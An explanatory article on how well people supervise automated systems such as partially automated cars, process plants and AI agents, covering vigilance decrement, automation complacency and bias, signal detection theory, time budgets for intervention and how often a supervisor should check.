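# Human monitoring of automated systems under attention load and time pressure

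## What supervising an automated system involves

In human supervision of automation, a machine carries out a task while a person watches, ready to step in if it fails. Pilots do this with autopilots, ships' officers with automatic steering, and control-room staff with chemical plants and reactors. Programmers and office workers now do it with AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step computer tasks with little direction. Here, *supervisor* means anyone with this job, including a patient who relies on an automated medical device or a reviewer who checks a system's output.

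The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a main safeguard for high-risk systems. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable. Its reliability depends in large part on what the person can do in the minutes or seconds when the machine is failing.

### Five steps on a motorway

A car with *partial automation* steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road throughout. This is Level 2 on the car industry's standard scale, which runs from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). According to PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public handout on the scale, the person in the seat is still driving, even with both feet off the pedals. SAE (2022), the engineering body behind the levels, describes the driver's duty as "you must steer, brake or accelerate as needed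 to maintain safety".

A car that has slowed by itself for stopped vehicles before may fail to slow for a lorry stopped in its lane. To prevent a crash, the driver then has to look at the road, notice the lorry, understand that it is standing still and that the car is not braking, decide whether to brake or swerve, and act. A fatal crash in 2016 began with a similar failure, when a Tesla on Autopilot did not detect a white truck crossing the highway against a bright sky. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), gives this case as an example of a system working beyond what it could interpret.

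Nuclear engineers divide the job in much the same way. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates operator error by separately assessing detection, understanding, decision-making, action and coordination between teams. Within detection, it separates attending to a source of information from perceiving what the source shows. The distinction matters for supervision because a driver can miss the lorry while looking at a phone or while looking straight at the road, and the remedies are different.

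The chance that a supervisor catches a given failure is then a product:

P(catch) = P(looking) × P(noticing, if looking) × P(deciding rightly, if noticed) × P(acting in time, if decided)

The third factor covers both understanding and deciding. A driver who mistakes the lorry for a moving one and does not brake has decided wrongly, whichever of the two steps failed. Each factor is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, as in the NRC's method, so the factors can be multiplied even when the steps influence one another.

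Suppose a driver watches the road 90% of the time, notices 90% of the failures in view, decides correctly how to respond to 95% of those, and acts in time on 90% of those correct decisions. Multiplying the four rates shows that the driver handles about 69% of failures, so nearly a third get through. A high rate at one stage cannot make up for a low rate at another. A driver who watches the road half the time will catch at most half the failures, however quickly they react.

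Researchers have named several ways in which particular links fail. *Automation complacency*, which lowers the first factor, means checking an automated system less than its failures warrant, typically while busy with another task. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) quotes aviation's incident-reporting system, which defines complacency more as a state of mind, a self-satisfaction resting on "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". The behavioural definition is more useful here because an observer can count how often somebody checks.

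The *vigilance decrement*, the fall in detection of rare signals as time on watch goes on, weakens the second factor. *Automation bias* affects the third. It means following a system's advice or output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong, and it can occur even when the supervisor has seen that evidence. EDPS adds that operators may also hold back from overruling a system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right. *Sleep inertia*, impaired performance in the minutes after waking, can weaken every step after the supervisor's eyes open. *Override authority*, the right and the technical means to stop, correct or take over from a system, bears only on the last factor, so it does not help a supervisor who has not noticed the problem.

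The formula is more a way to keep track of the steps than a model of the mind. It is easy to misuse, because rates measured in different settings cannot safely be multiplied together. For example, the noticing rate of fresh volunteers who expect a fault is a poor estimate of the rate for a driver in the third hour of an uneventful trip. The steps also depend on what the person knew beforehand. Researchers call this *situation awareness*, and Gawron gives its usual three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending them, and projecting what will happen next. A driver who looks up at the last second has to check whether the next lane is free, which a driver who had been following the traffic would already know.

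### The time budget

All of this has to fit into the time there is. The *time budget* is the time between the first detectable sign of a failure and the last moment at which action prevents harm. The condition for a successful rescue is:

time to look + time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time budget

By a rough calculation, a driver supervising an automated car may have only a few seconds to intervene. At 120 km/h the car covers about 33 metres a second, and hard braking on a dry road (8 metres per second squared) takes about 69 metres to stop it. If a stationary lorry comes into view at 200 metres, the driver has 131 metres, or 3.9 seconds, in which to start braking. But seeing the lorry doesn't tell the driver that the automation has failed. If the car normally begins to slow at 150 metres, nothing looks wrong until it passes that point, and a driver who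 trusts the system and waits to see whether it will brake has only 2.4 seconds left.

In slower systems, the same condition determines how often a supervisor has to check. If an operator looks at a screen every ten minutes for a fault that does its damage in two, a check has about a one-in-five chance of falling within those two minutes. If understanding the fault and acting on it take thirty seconds, the check has to fall within the first ninety seconds, and the chance drops to 15%. From here on, *monitoring* means looking at a system often and closely enough to notice a failure while something can still be done, so an operator who makes every ten-minute check on time is still not monitoring for this fault.

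Neither side of the inequality is a fixed number. Light, weather and speed change the budget, and people differ. The NRC treats the time required and the time available as two probability distributions and works out the chance that the first exceeds the second. For the time required, its staff recommend a lognormal curve, which has a long tail on the slow side, because most control-room crews finish near the median and a few take far longer. An average response can thus fit comfortably inside an average budget while rescues still fail, in the cases where a slow person meets a short budget. The NRC then combines the two ways of failing:

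P(error) = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Here Pc is the chance that the supervisor makes a mistake in the steps when there is enough time, and Pt is the chance that time runs out. If Pc is 5% and Pt is 10%, the supervisor fails 14.5% of the time. Time pressure raises Pc because people make more mistakes when they hurry, so a short time limit can cause failures even when the supervisor finishes in time.

### Misses and false alarms

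A supervisor can also fail by stepping in when nothing is wrong. Signal detection theory, a standard tool of psychology, accounts for both this error and missed problems. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, say it applies wherever people must tell two kinds of stimulus apart. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people checking AI systems for inaccurate and unfair outputs.

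There are four possible outcomes. Braking for a stopped lorry is a *hit* and driving into it is a *miss*. Braking hard for a harmless shadow is a *false alarm*, and ignoring the shadow is a *correct rejection*. Two separate qualities of the person affect how often each outcome occurs. *Sensitivity* is how well the person can tell a failure from normal running. The other is willingness to respond, or the threshold, which is how suspicious something has to look before the person acts.

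Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 actions by an AI agent, of which 10 are faulty. The reviewer stops 90% of the faulty ones and, by mistake, 30% of the sound ones. That makes 9 hits, 1 miss and 297 false alarms, so only about 3% of the stops are justified. To get sensitivity, written d′, one converts each rate into a distance on the normal curve and subtracts:

d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.30) = 1.28 − (−0.52) ≈ 1.81

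The two rates and the result come from a worked exercise in WISE's *Signal Detection*, a statistics teaching page. Suppose the same reviewer gets tired of stopping good work and demands stronger grounds before objecting, so that the false-alarm rate falls to 5%. If sensitivity stays at 1.81, the hit rate drops to about 56%. The reviewer then wrongly stops about 50 actions instead of 297, and catches five or six of the ten faults instead of nine.

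A fall in detections doesn't by itself show whether a supervisor has become worse at seeing failures or only more reluctant to report them, since reluctance can grow without any change in eyesight or knowledge. Better displays might help a supervisor see failures. Reluctance depends on the consequences of false alarms and misses for the supervisor, and on how often failures occur. Someone who has seen a thousand sound actions in a row has reason to doubt that the next odd-looking one is faulty.

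### Approving, watching, or neither

How much a lapse in attention matters depends on what the machine does in the meantime. In the debate on robotic weapons, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used an influential set of labels to sort the weapons into those that use force only on a human command ("in the loop"), those that act while an operator watches and can override them ("on the loop"), and those that act with no human input ("out of the loop").

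Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, find the loop a poor metaphor and ask instead whether the output would occur without the person. The person is a gate if each action needs their approval to go ahead, and a switch if the process runs by default while they watch and may intervene. A driver using partial automation is a switch, and so is a manager who has an hour to veto a decision before it takes effect. If the manager must sign the decision instead, they are a gate, even if signing is routine.

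A gate stops the work until a person responds, which seems safer because inattention alone doesn't let a failure through. But the person can approve an action without checking it. AI agents often use such gates, asking the user for permission as they work, and Mitchell and colleagues stress that the user is trying to get a job done at the same time. *Approval fatigue* is the decline in scrutiny when a person is repeatedly asked to approve a system's actions.

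When a person supervises a system with a switch, their control depends on how well they watch it. Human Rights Watch therefore counted "on the loop" weapons as fully autonomous when human supervision is very limited. The same reasoning applies to a partially automated car whose driver has fallen asleep, since the driver is supervising the car in name only. A *driver monitoring system* tries to keep the driver watching by using a camera or sensor to judge whether they are attentive and issuing warnings.

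When nobody watches, safety has to come from *internal controls*, which are limits, checks, alarms, shutdowns and fallbacks built into a system that act without a person. Many of them work by bringing the system to a *safe state*, a condition it can enter on its own and stay in without harm, such as a stopped train. People still contribute, but in advance. In Baum and Laux's example, emergency braking in a car happens too fast for anyone to correct, but a person may set the distance at which it triggers. The same car might ask for confirmation before changing lanes and choose its route unless someone objects, so one vehicle can combine all three arrangements.

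In *conditional automation*, Level 3 on the SAE scale, the driver may look away but must be available to take over on request, according to *Levels of Automation*, a chart from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. At Level 4 the car needs no human driver within its service area. The Level 3 design gives the looking and noticing to the machine and leaves the rest to the person, so the critical quantity is *takeover time*, the time a person needs to resume control after a request or a failure. The design also assumes that the car can detect when it has reached its limits. EDPS lists this among the common false assumptions about automated systems, which are often poor at assessing their own limits and may have no mechanism for handing over control.

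### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper mainly about process plants, is the classic statement of the problem. It argues that automating a job can increase the difficulties with its human operator. Designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate what they can and leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. The result is an arbitrary collection of tasks that includes taking over when things go wrong.

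Taking over requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a plant run itself may in effect be a beginner again when something unusual happens and running the plant takes more skill than normal. The operator also lacks knowledge of the current situation. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a person who must take over in a hurry has no time to do this. She also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Mitchell and colleagues raise the same worry about people who learn a task with an AI agent from the start.

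Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for an operator to judge whether a computer is doing its job properly when the computer is there because it does that job better than the operator. Her claim is too strong for some systems. No driver could check each small steering correction in real time, but almost any driver can see that the car is heading for a lorry. The claim holds better where a bad decision looks much like a good one until its effects appear. Automatic control can even hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

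Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. An aircraft in flight cannot be shut down, so a person or an automatic system must stabilise it. For failures that unfold within a few seconds, she saw no role for the operator and wrote that the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot achieve that and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the plant should not be built. Slower failures leave time for a person to respond, but only if the person notices them, which she also doubted. Citing vigilance studies, she wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and someone must notice if the alarm stops working.

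## Watching for failures that seldom come

During the Second World War, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for the small blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked for an investigation, and the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes the psychologist Norman Mackworth's response as the first systematic attempt to study vigilance in a laboratory. His experiments tested the simplest case of monitoring, in which a rested person has nothing to do but watch.

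### Mackworth's clock

Mackworth's volunteers watched a six-inch pointer travel round a plain white surface, moving the same distance every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and they had to report the skip. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one movement in 100. Some volunteers watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

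Accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half-hour and then more gradually over the rest of the two hours. According to the National Academies chapter, the decline in many later experiments was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. The initial detection rate matters as much as the size of the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of some 75 years of this research, reproduces curves from three laboratories that used about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from near 85% to about 75%. In the other two, it fell from roughly 70% to slightly above 50%, so observers missed nearly a third of the signals even at the start.

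A half-hour break restored performance completely. Some volunteers also had to listen for a telephone message during a two-hour watch. Waiting for it made their performance worse overall, but when a message urging them to try harder came after an hour, their detection rose sharply. Mackworth told another group to expect more signals while an aircraft on a second display crossed a danger zone, but this made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* attributes the call's effect to the interruption, because urging people to be attentive did nothing alone. Telling people how well they were doing also reduced or removed the decline.

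An experiment for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) used a task closer to a real job. Fifty-two people each watched a simulated air traffic display with 16 targets for two hours, and the characters beside one of the targets changed ten times in each half-hour. The watchers took significantly longer to notice the changes as the session went on, and a supervisor who notices a failure later has less time to respond to it.

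### Seeing less or reporting less

When detections fall during a watch, either the observer's sensitivity has dropped or their threshold for reporting has risen. In 1979, Raja Parasuraman tried to establish when each happens. According to *The vigilance decrement*, he had four groups listen to sounds for three 15-minute blocks, at 15 or 30 sounds a minute. Two groups had to pick out the noise bursts that contained a tone. The other two heard only tones and had to notice when one was slightly louder, which meant comparing each tone with a remembered standard.

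Correct detections and false alarms both fell in all four groups, as one would expect if people were growing more cautious. Sensitivity fell only in the group that heard tones at the fast rate and had to compare each one with memory. In a second experiment, with lights, sensitivity again fell only in the task that required a comparison with memory.

Later work has complicated this result. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found losses of sensitivity in most of them, across many kinds of task. Thomson and colleagues objected in 2016 that many modern vigilance tasks are so easy that people make almost no false alarms. If people then become more reluctant to report a signal, they miss more signals but can't make many fewer false alarms, so their caution looks like a loss of sensitivity. To test this, they had people watch for words naming four-legged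 animals and included some names of other creatures to prompt false alarms. When they analysed only the responses to the targets and the names of other creatures, the loss of sensitivity disappeared but the growing caution remained.

A third possibility is that the watcher stops paying attention for a few seconds, by looking away, daydreaming or, in the extreme case, falling asleep. Such a lapse produces neither detections nor false alarms, and in averaged data it is hard to distinguish from a mixture of caution and poorer perception. In 2021, McCarley and Yamani separated the three by varying the strength of the signals, because a person whose attention has lapsed misses even the obvious ones. They found evidence of all three. But when other researchers applied the method to a large existing data set, lapses accounted for the apparent loss of sensitivity.

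Growing caution is the best supported of the three explanations, and lapses of attention probably account for some of what earlier researchers took for failing perception. A supervisor's vigilance decrement therefore arises at several stages between looking and acting, and a sharper display does little to help when the supervisor's attention has wandered.

### A single failure

Mackworth's skips were rare compared with the pointer's ordinary movements, but they still came every couple of minutes. A supervisor of reliable automation may see one failure in a whole shift, or none. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, came closer to those conditions by giving each participant one automation failure to find in a 30-minute session. One group monitored an automated engine display in a flight simulation while also steering and managing fuel. Another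 did only the engine monitoring, and a third did a simple visual vigilance task.

In the first and third groups, more people caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The group that only monitored the engines did equally well early and late. So half an hour of watching does not always make people less vigilant, and a moderately complex display with no competing work may hold attention better than a very simple one. The result is weak evidence about a six-hour watch, or about a person's thousandth uneventful watch. The decline in the busy group also involves divided attention, which is a different problem from watching with nothing else to do.

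### Hazards on an automated drive

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, studied this question in partially automated driving. Their participants sat in a simulated car that drove itself for 40 minutes and pressed a button on the steering wheel when they saw another vehicle stopped dangerously at a junction, a hazard the automation could not detect. *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018), a release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that the 22 young adults detected 30% fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning. They also reacted more slowly and described the monitoring as difficult and stressful.

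The same team then tested 60 licensed drivers, telling them they would not need the wheel or pedals (Rice University, *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers*, 2019). The simulated car travelled at 60 miles an hour through fog for 40 minutes. A stopped vehicle appeared every two seconds for half the drivers and every four seconds for the rest. Each stayed in view for about a third of a second, and roughly one in 19 vehicles stuck out into the lane. The vehicles alternated between left and right for some drivers and appeared on a random side for others.

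Hazard detection fell between the first and second ten minutes and then levelled off. The drop over the whole drive ranged from 6% in the easiest version, with slow and predictable vehicles, to 20% in the hardest. Drivers caught fewer hazards overall when the vehicles came faster or from an unpredictable side. False alarms also fell over the drive, which suggests drivers grew more cautious about judging something a hazard.

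These conditions were hard and unlike ordinary driving. A driver in the fast version judged 1,200 parked cars in 40 minutes, which no motorway demands, and pressing a button is much easier than taking back control of a car. Because people tire at the wheel of any car, a comparison with manual driving is useful. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2024) made that comparison in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* and found that vigilance declined more steeply during automated driving.

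### Why attention fades

According to one family of theories, watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention faster than the brain can restore it, so performance falls. The opposing view is that watching is too dull, and people have so little to do that responding becomes automatic and their minds wander. A third explanation is that people begin a watch expecting more signals than actually come, and sensibly become slower to report one as they learn the true rate.

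The first two theories recommend opposite remedies, since an overloaded supervisor needs less to do and an underloaded one might benefit from an extra task. They also differ in what they predict about effort, because somebody who has stopped trying should report little workload or stress. *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) measured both during vigilance tasks and concluded in favour of the overload theory. The 2019 driving experiment partly supports that conclusion. Its drivers rated mental demand, effort and frustration well above the middle of the scale, and they did worse when they had more to inspect.

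That experiment is weaker evidence for exhaustion than it first appears. If attention runs out, performance should decline faster when the work is harder, but the differences in decline between the easy and hard versions were too small to be statistically reliable. Greenlee's team also relied on a fall in sensitivity, measured with A′, but simulations that McCarley and colleagues published in 2021 show that a change in caution alone can produce a false drop in A′.

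Sharpe and Tyndall point out in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that the exhaustion theory also does not fully explain why people begin to decline so soon, or why a brief break or a change of task restores them so quickly. Mackworth's telephone message, for example, revived people who had had no rest. Boredom explains that better, and a simulator study from the Technical University of Munich, *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, attributes the decline in partially automated driving to monotony. But mind-wandering does not easily explain why performance also declines in complex and engaging tasks. Sharpe and Tyndall describe a compromise in which the control that keeps attention on the task and suppresses other thoughts tires, but attention itself does not run out.

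Craig's 1978 reanalysis of 30 published studies supports the third explanation. Participants tended to report too many signals at first, then moved towards the true rate. Experimenters often encourage this unintentionally. In the 2019 driving study, for example, one vehicle in ten was dangerous during practice, about twice the rate in the drive itself, and the researchers accepted that this might explain the growing caution.

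Adjustment cannot fully explain the decline, though. In 1963 Jane Mackworth and Taylor ran a version in which people knew how the signals were distributed and had to choose between alternatives, so reluctance to report could not affect the score, yet sensitivity still fell. *The vigilance decrement* concludes that no single theory will explain all the findings and that several causes often operate together. That seems right, so a remedy that works in one control room may fail in another.

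### What rarity does to a good supervisor

Rare failures are harder to catch even for someone who never tires. If a supervisor checks 200 operations a day, five days a week, a failure rate of one in 100 means two failures a day on average, one in 1,000 means one a week, and one in 10,000 means one every ten weeks. At the lowest rate, there is about a two-in-three chance that four full working weeks will pass without a failure.

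Now suppose that an operation looks slightly odd. A supervisor who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible should stop it only if

L > (chance it is sound ÷ chance it is faulty) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

Here L is how many times more likely that odd appearance is in a faulty operation than in a sound one. If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, then to justify an alarm L has to exceed about 1 when one operation in 100 fails, 10 when one in 1,000 fails, and 100 when one in 10,000 fails. The table shows the consequences for a supervisor with a sensitivity (d′) of 3, much higher than the reviewer's 1.81 in the earlier example.

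| Failure rate | One failure every | Failures caught | False alarms per 1,000 sound operations | Failures missed per million operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | half day | 93% | 67 | about 660 |
| 1 in 1,000 | week | 77% | 12 | about 230 |
| 1 in 10,000 | ten weeks | 49% | 1 | about 50 |

The supervisor's eyesight, knowledge and effort are the same in every row. The catch rate falls by almost half because the supervisor has less reason to suspect any particular operation as failures become rarer. Making the machine more reliable is still worthwhile, since far fewer failures get through in total, but when it fails 100 times less often, missed failures fall only about 13-fold. In a safety case, applying the 93% catch rate measured at the first failure rate to the third would give an estimate of about 7 missed failures per million operations instead of 50.

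In experiments, people shift in this direction, though imperfectly. Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of targets from 2% to 36% in 1969 and found that both correct detections and false alarms rose as targets became more common. Expectations also carry over from one session to another. The National Academies chapter cites several studies in which people who had trained with frequent signals later did better than people who had trained with rare ones, regardless of the rate they then faced. This is a reason to train supervisors on plenty of failures, and to distrust a test of human oversight in which one case in ten is faulty if the real figure is one in several thousand.

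### From the laboratory to the job

Critics of this research say that laboratory results exaggerate the problem because the volunteers are usually novices doing a meaningless task, with no feedback and nothing at stake. Experienced operators know which parts of a process tend to go wrong and when, so they do not need to attend equally to everything all the time. Some laboratory findings support the critics. In experiments by Adams and others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources of signals for several hours, and their performance declined little or not at all, though they missed many signals throughout. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) reviewed the published experiments on driving and found little overlap between their tasks and the classic vigilance decrement. They thought it was still unclear what vigilance consists of on a real road.

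Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, accept that experience, feedback and task structure change how much performance declines over time, but argue that the decline doesn't go away. They cite a recent review of occupational studies that found performance worsening within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work. Among lifeguards, experience affected the decline but never eliminated it. Sharpe and Tyndall make a similar point about elite soldiers and expert meditators, who can concentrate for unusually long periods but still show lapses when researchers look closely.

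The reply is convincing on whether trained people decline, but less so on how much. Sharpe and colleagues say that time on task alone explains most of the variation in performance in many of these studies, citing effect sizes (partial eta squared) that often exceed 0.70. That statistic leaves out variation due to other factors, including steady differences between people, so it can be high even when the fall in detection is modest. Evidence from real roads is also limited. Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues (2024), in *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, used a detection task to measure drivers' vigilance in four partially automated cars on the road, but noted that the method's accuracy for such driving was still unproven.

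Still, the objection depends on people getting feedback, which supervisors of reliable automation lack. A lifeguard or a radiologist meets real cases fairly often. Someone watching a system that fails once in 10,000 operations gets only a handful of chances a year to learn what a failure looks like, and may never hear about missed failures that caused no harm. Sharpe and colleagues expect the problem to grow as AI takes over patient triage, the first reading of scans and fault detection in industrial plants, because the people who used to do this work will instead be checking output that is usually right.

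Prendez (2026), in *Vigilance Decrement Measurement, Prediction, and Intervention Design in Safety-Critical Environments*, reviewed 52 studies and found 18 kinds of remedy for the decline in vigilance. The most sustainable in real workplaces were sleep and breaks, things people eat or drink, meditation, and changes to the task. According to Sharpe and colleagues, caffeine and the wakefulness drug modafinil can reduce the decline substantially but do not eliminate it. Good evidence has supported breaks since Mackworth, and they are easy to arrange wherever a second person can take over. However, Sharpe and colleagues report that the field has no agreed standard, based on vigilance research, for how long one person should monitor without stopping.

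## Supervising while doing something else

Most supervisors have other work to do while they watch. Pilots talk to air traffic control while the autopilot flies, and a programmer may do other work while an AI agent runs, glancing over only to answer its requests for permission. A second task draws the supervisor's eyes away, which lowers the chance of looking at all, the first factor in the chain. Molloy and Parasuraman's single-failure experiment gave some evidence of this, since people got worse at monitoring the engine display during the session only if they also had other tasks.

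### Four gauges and two other jobs

The standard demonstration comes from a slightly earlier experiment by the same laboratory. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults a simple flight simulation with three tasks on one screen. Participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level, and watched four temperature and pressure gauges. Software did most of the gauge monitoring.

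Sixteen times every ten minutes, one of the gauge pointers shifted from its normal position. Usually a red light came on and the software corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and participants had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key before the fault cleared by itself. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the gauges were automated. They also said that the software was not completely reliable and participants had to catch whatever it missed.

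The software caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for some participants and 9 of the 16 for others. For the rest, it alternated between the two rates. Everyone completed four half-hour sessions, and the software caught no faults in the last 20 minutes.

People with the alternating software were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while those whose software performed at a constant rate caught only about a third. The gap was statistically reliable from the second ten-minute block onwards. When the software shut down, the constant group improved but never matched the alternating group.

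A fairly small difference in how often people looked at the gauges could produce a gap of that size. Each missed fault stayed on the gauges for ten seconds. Someone who glanced at them every 12 seconds (five times a minute) and always noticed a fault when it was there would catch about 83% of faults, while someone equally observant who glanced every 30 seconds (twice a minute) would catch a third.

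It made no significant difference whether the software missed two faults or seven in each block, as long as the number stayed the same. The rarity of failures therefore can't explain the result, although it matters a great deal in other settings. The researchers' explanation was that people form an opinion of a machine early and stop revising it unless its behaviour keeps changing.

In two experiments with 40 people, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, again found that participants doing all three tasks were much worse at detecting failures when the software's reliability was constant than when it varied. But when monitoring the gauges was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently whether reliability was constant or varied.

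Failures in these experiments came every minute or every few minutes, so the single-task result is weak evidence of how well a person with no other work would monitor if failures came about once a week. The software was also much less reliable than an airline would accept. That makes the neglect more striking, because people whose software missed seven faults in every ten minutes had plenty of evidence that it needed watching.

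In another experiment in the 1992 report, people shifted their attention from an automated task to the ones they still did by hand. Eighteen people did two of the three tasks manually while software did the third, and they had to note any small lapses in the automated one. Afterwards they reported noticing half the lapses when the software handled the joystick task, 40% when it handled the gauges and 25% when it handled the fuel. These figures are rough because they depend on memory. People did the joystick and gauge tasks better when software took over another task, although the benefit faded with practice.

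Instructions can move attention in the same way. Stasch and Mack, in *When automation fails*, had 48 people do a similar set of tasks, sometimes telling them to put the joystick task first because of a simulated storm and sometimes telling them to treat all the tasks equally. When told to put the joystick first, they steered more accurately but caught 13% fewer gauge faults and reacted to them more slowly. When software reliably handled the joystick task, they caught 9% more gauge faults than when they steered by hand. An employer who tells a supervisor to concentrate on other work while watching a machine should expect the other work to improve and the monitoring to get worse.

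### Complacency and bias as problems of attention

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on automation complacency and automation bias, which psychologists had usually studied separately. Automation bias produces errors of omission, when a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong recommendation. A pharmacist who relies on software to flag dangerous drug combinations makes an error of omission by handing over a harmful pair the software didn't flag, and an error of commission by withholding a safe medicine because of a mistaken flag, despite having the correct information at hand.

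Parasuraman and Manzey argued that automation complacency and automation bias overlap because attention is central to both. A busy person gives less attention to whatever the machine seems to be handling. If nothing goes wrong, the person has no reason to change the habit and becomes a little less likely to check next time. When the machine gives advice, less attention means that the person either doesn't look up the contrary evidence or looks at it without thinking much about it. How much attention drops depends on the person, the situation and the machine together, including the machine's past reliability and the amount of other work.

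On this account, even a conscientious person can become complacent because they have to watch two tasks at once. This helps explain why the obvious remedies work poorly. The review found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. Practice may even increase complacency if the machine works correctly throughout. The review also found automation bias in experts, and in teams as well as individuals, and it persisted despite training and instructions.

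The finding about training needs some qualification, because experiencing an aid's errors seems to improve checking more than being warned about them. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey exposed some participants to wrong diagnoses from an automated aid during training, instead of only warning them that the aid could be wrong. Those participants later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but some people still followed a wrong one.

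### How often should a supervisor look?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missed failures do not prove complacency. A supervisor with several jobs cannot watch the automation constantly, so even one who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. To show that a supervisor was complacent, one has to work out how often they should have checked the automation and then show that they checked it less often.

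Suppose a pump in a factory fails once in every 100 hours of running, and each failure wastes £10 of product a minute until the operator notices. A check costs £1, because it interrupts other work. If the checks are T minutes apart, a failure goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes on average, so

cost per minute = (cost of a check ÷ T) + (failures per minute × loss per minute × T ÷ 2)

Frequent checks make the first term large and rare checks make the second term large. The total is lowest when

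T = √(2 × cost of a check ÷ (failures per minute × loss per minute))

If a pump fails once in 6,000 minutes, the best interval between checks is about 35 minutes. If it fails a hundred times less often, the best interval is ten times longer, nearly six hours. An operator who checks such a reliable pump twice a shift is not complacent, even though a failure may waste product for hours before anyone notices.

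The answer is different when the damage comes all at once, after a short deadline. Take a driver who can prevent a crash only by looking at the road within three seconds of the first sign of a failure. A look is worthwhile if

chance that a failure began in the last three seconds × cost of a crash > cost of the look

Suppose the car fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours and a crash costs £1 million. There are 1.2 million three-second periods in 1,000 hours, so each look is worth about 83p. If the driver's time is worth £20 an hour, giving up three seconds of reading messages costs less than 2p. The same calculation applies to every three-second period, so the driver should watch the road throughout. If the car fails a hundred times less often, a look is worth less than 1p and the driver should, on these figures, stop looking altogether. An occasional glance is not the best policy in either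 case.

Moray and Inagaki's objection therefore holds when failures are rare enough or slow enough for the effort of looking to matter, and the supervisor has good grounds for believing so. A plant operator with years of maintenance records may have such grounds, but a new car owner does not. If the car fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours, the first 100 hours still have about a 90% chance of passing without a dangerous failure, so a good first few months tell the driver very little. The driver may also ignore the part of the £1 million that falls on other people, in which case looking stops being worthwhile for the driver long before it does for everyone else.

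The objection is partly persuasive for the gauge experiments, because the researchers had told participants to concentrate on the other tasks, and a missed fault cleared itself after ten seconds with no lasting harm. But the people with alternating software caught far more faults and did no worse at the joystick and fuel tasks. The others could apparently have checked the gauges more often without doing much worse at those tasks, although a study with 24 participants could easily miss a small difference. Bahner and colleagues later answered the objection more directly by working out which readings a person needed to verify each automated diagnosis. They found that participants on average looked up too few of them.

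Even when checking infrequently is the best policy, the supervisor won't see a failure that occurs between checks until the next one. If a design relies on a person to catch a failure within three seconds, that person has to look within those three seconds. If the work gives them good reason to look elsewhere, the design is at fault, and calling the supervisor complacent after an accident won't fix it.

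### Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

How often a supervisor checks a machine depends on the supervisor's other work and the machine's track record, and may also depend on how much of the job the machine has taken over. A machine can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry the action out. Researchers say the *degree of automation* is higher when a machine takes on later stages of this sequence or leaves the person less to do within a stage. For example, software that recommends a treatment has a higher degree of automation than software that only lists abnormal test results.

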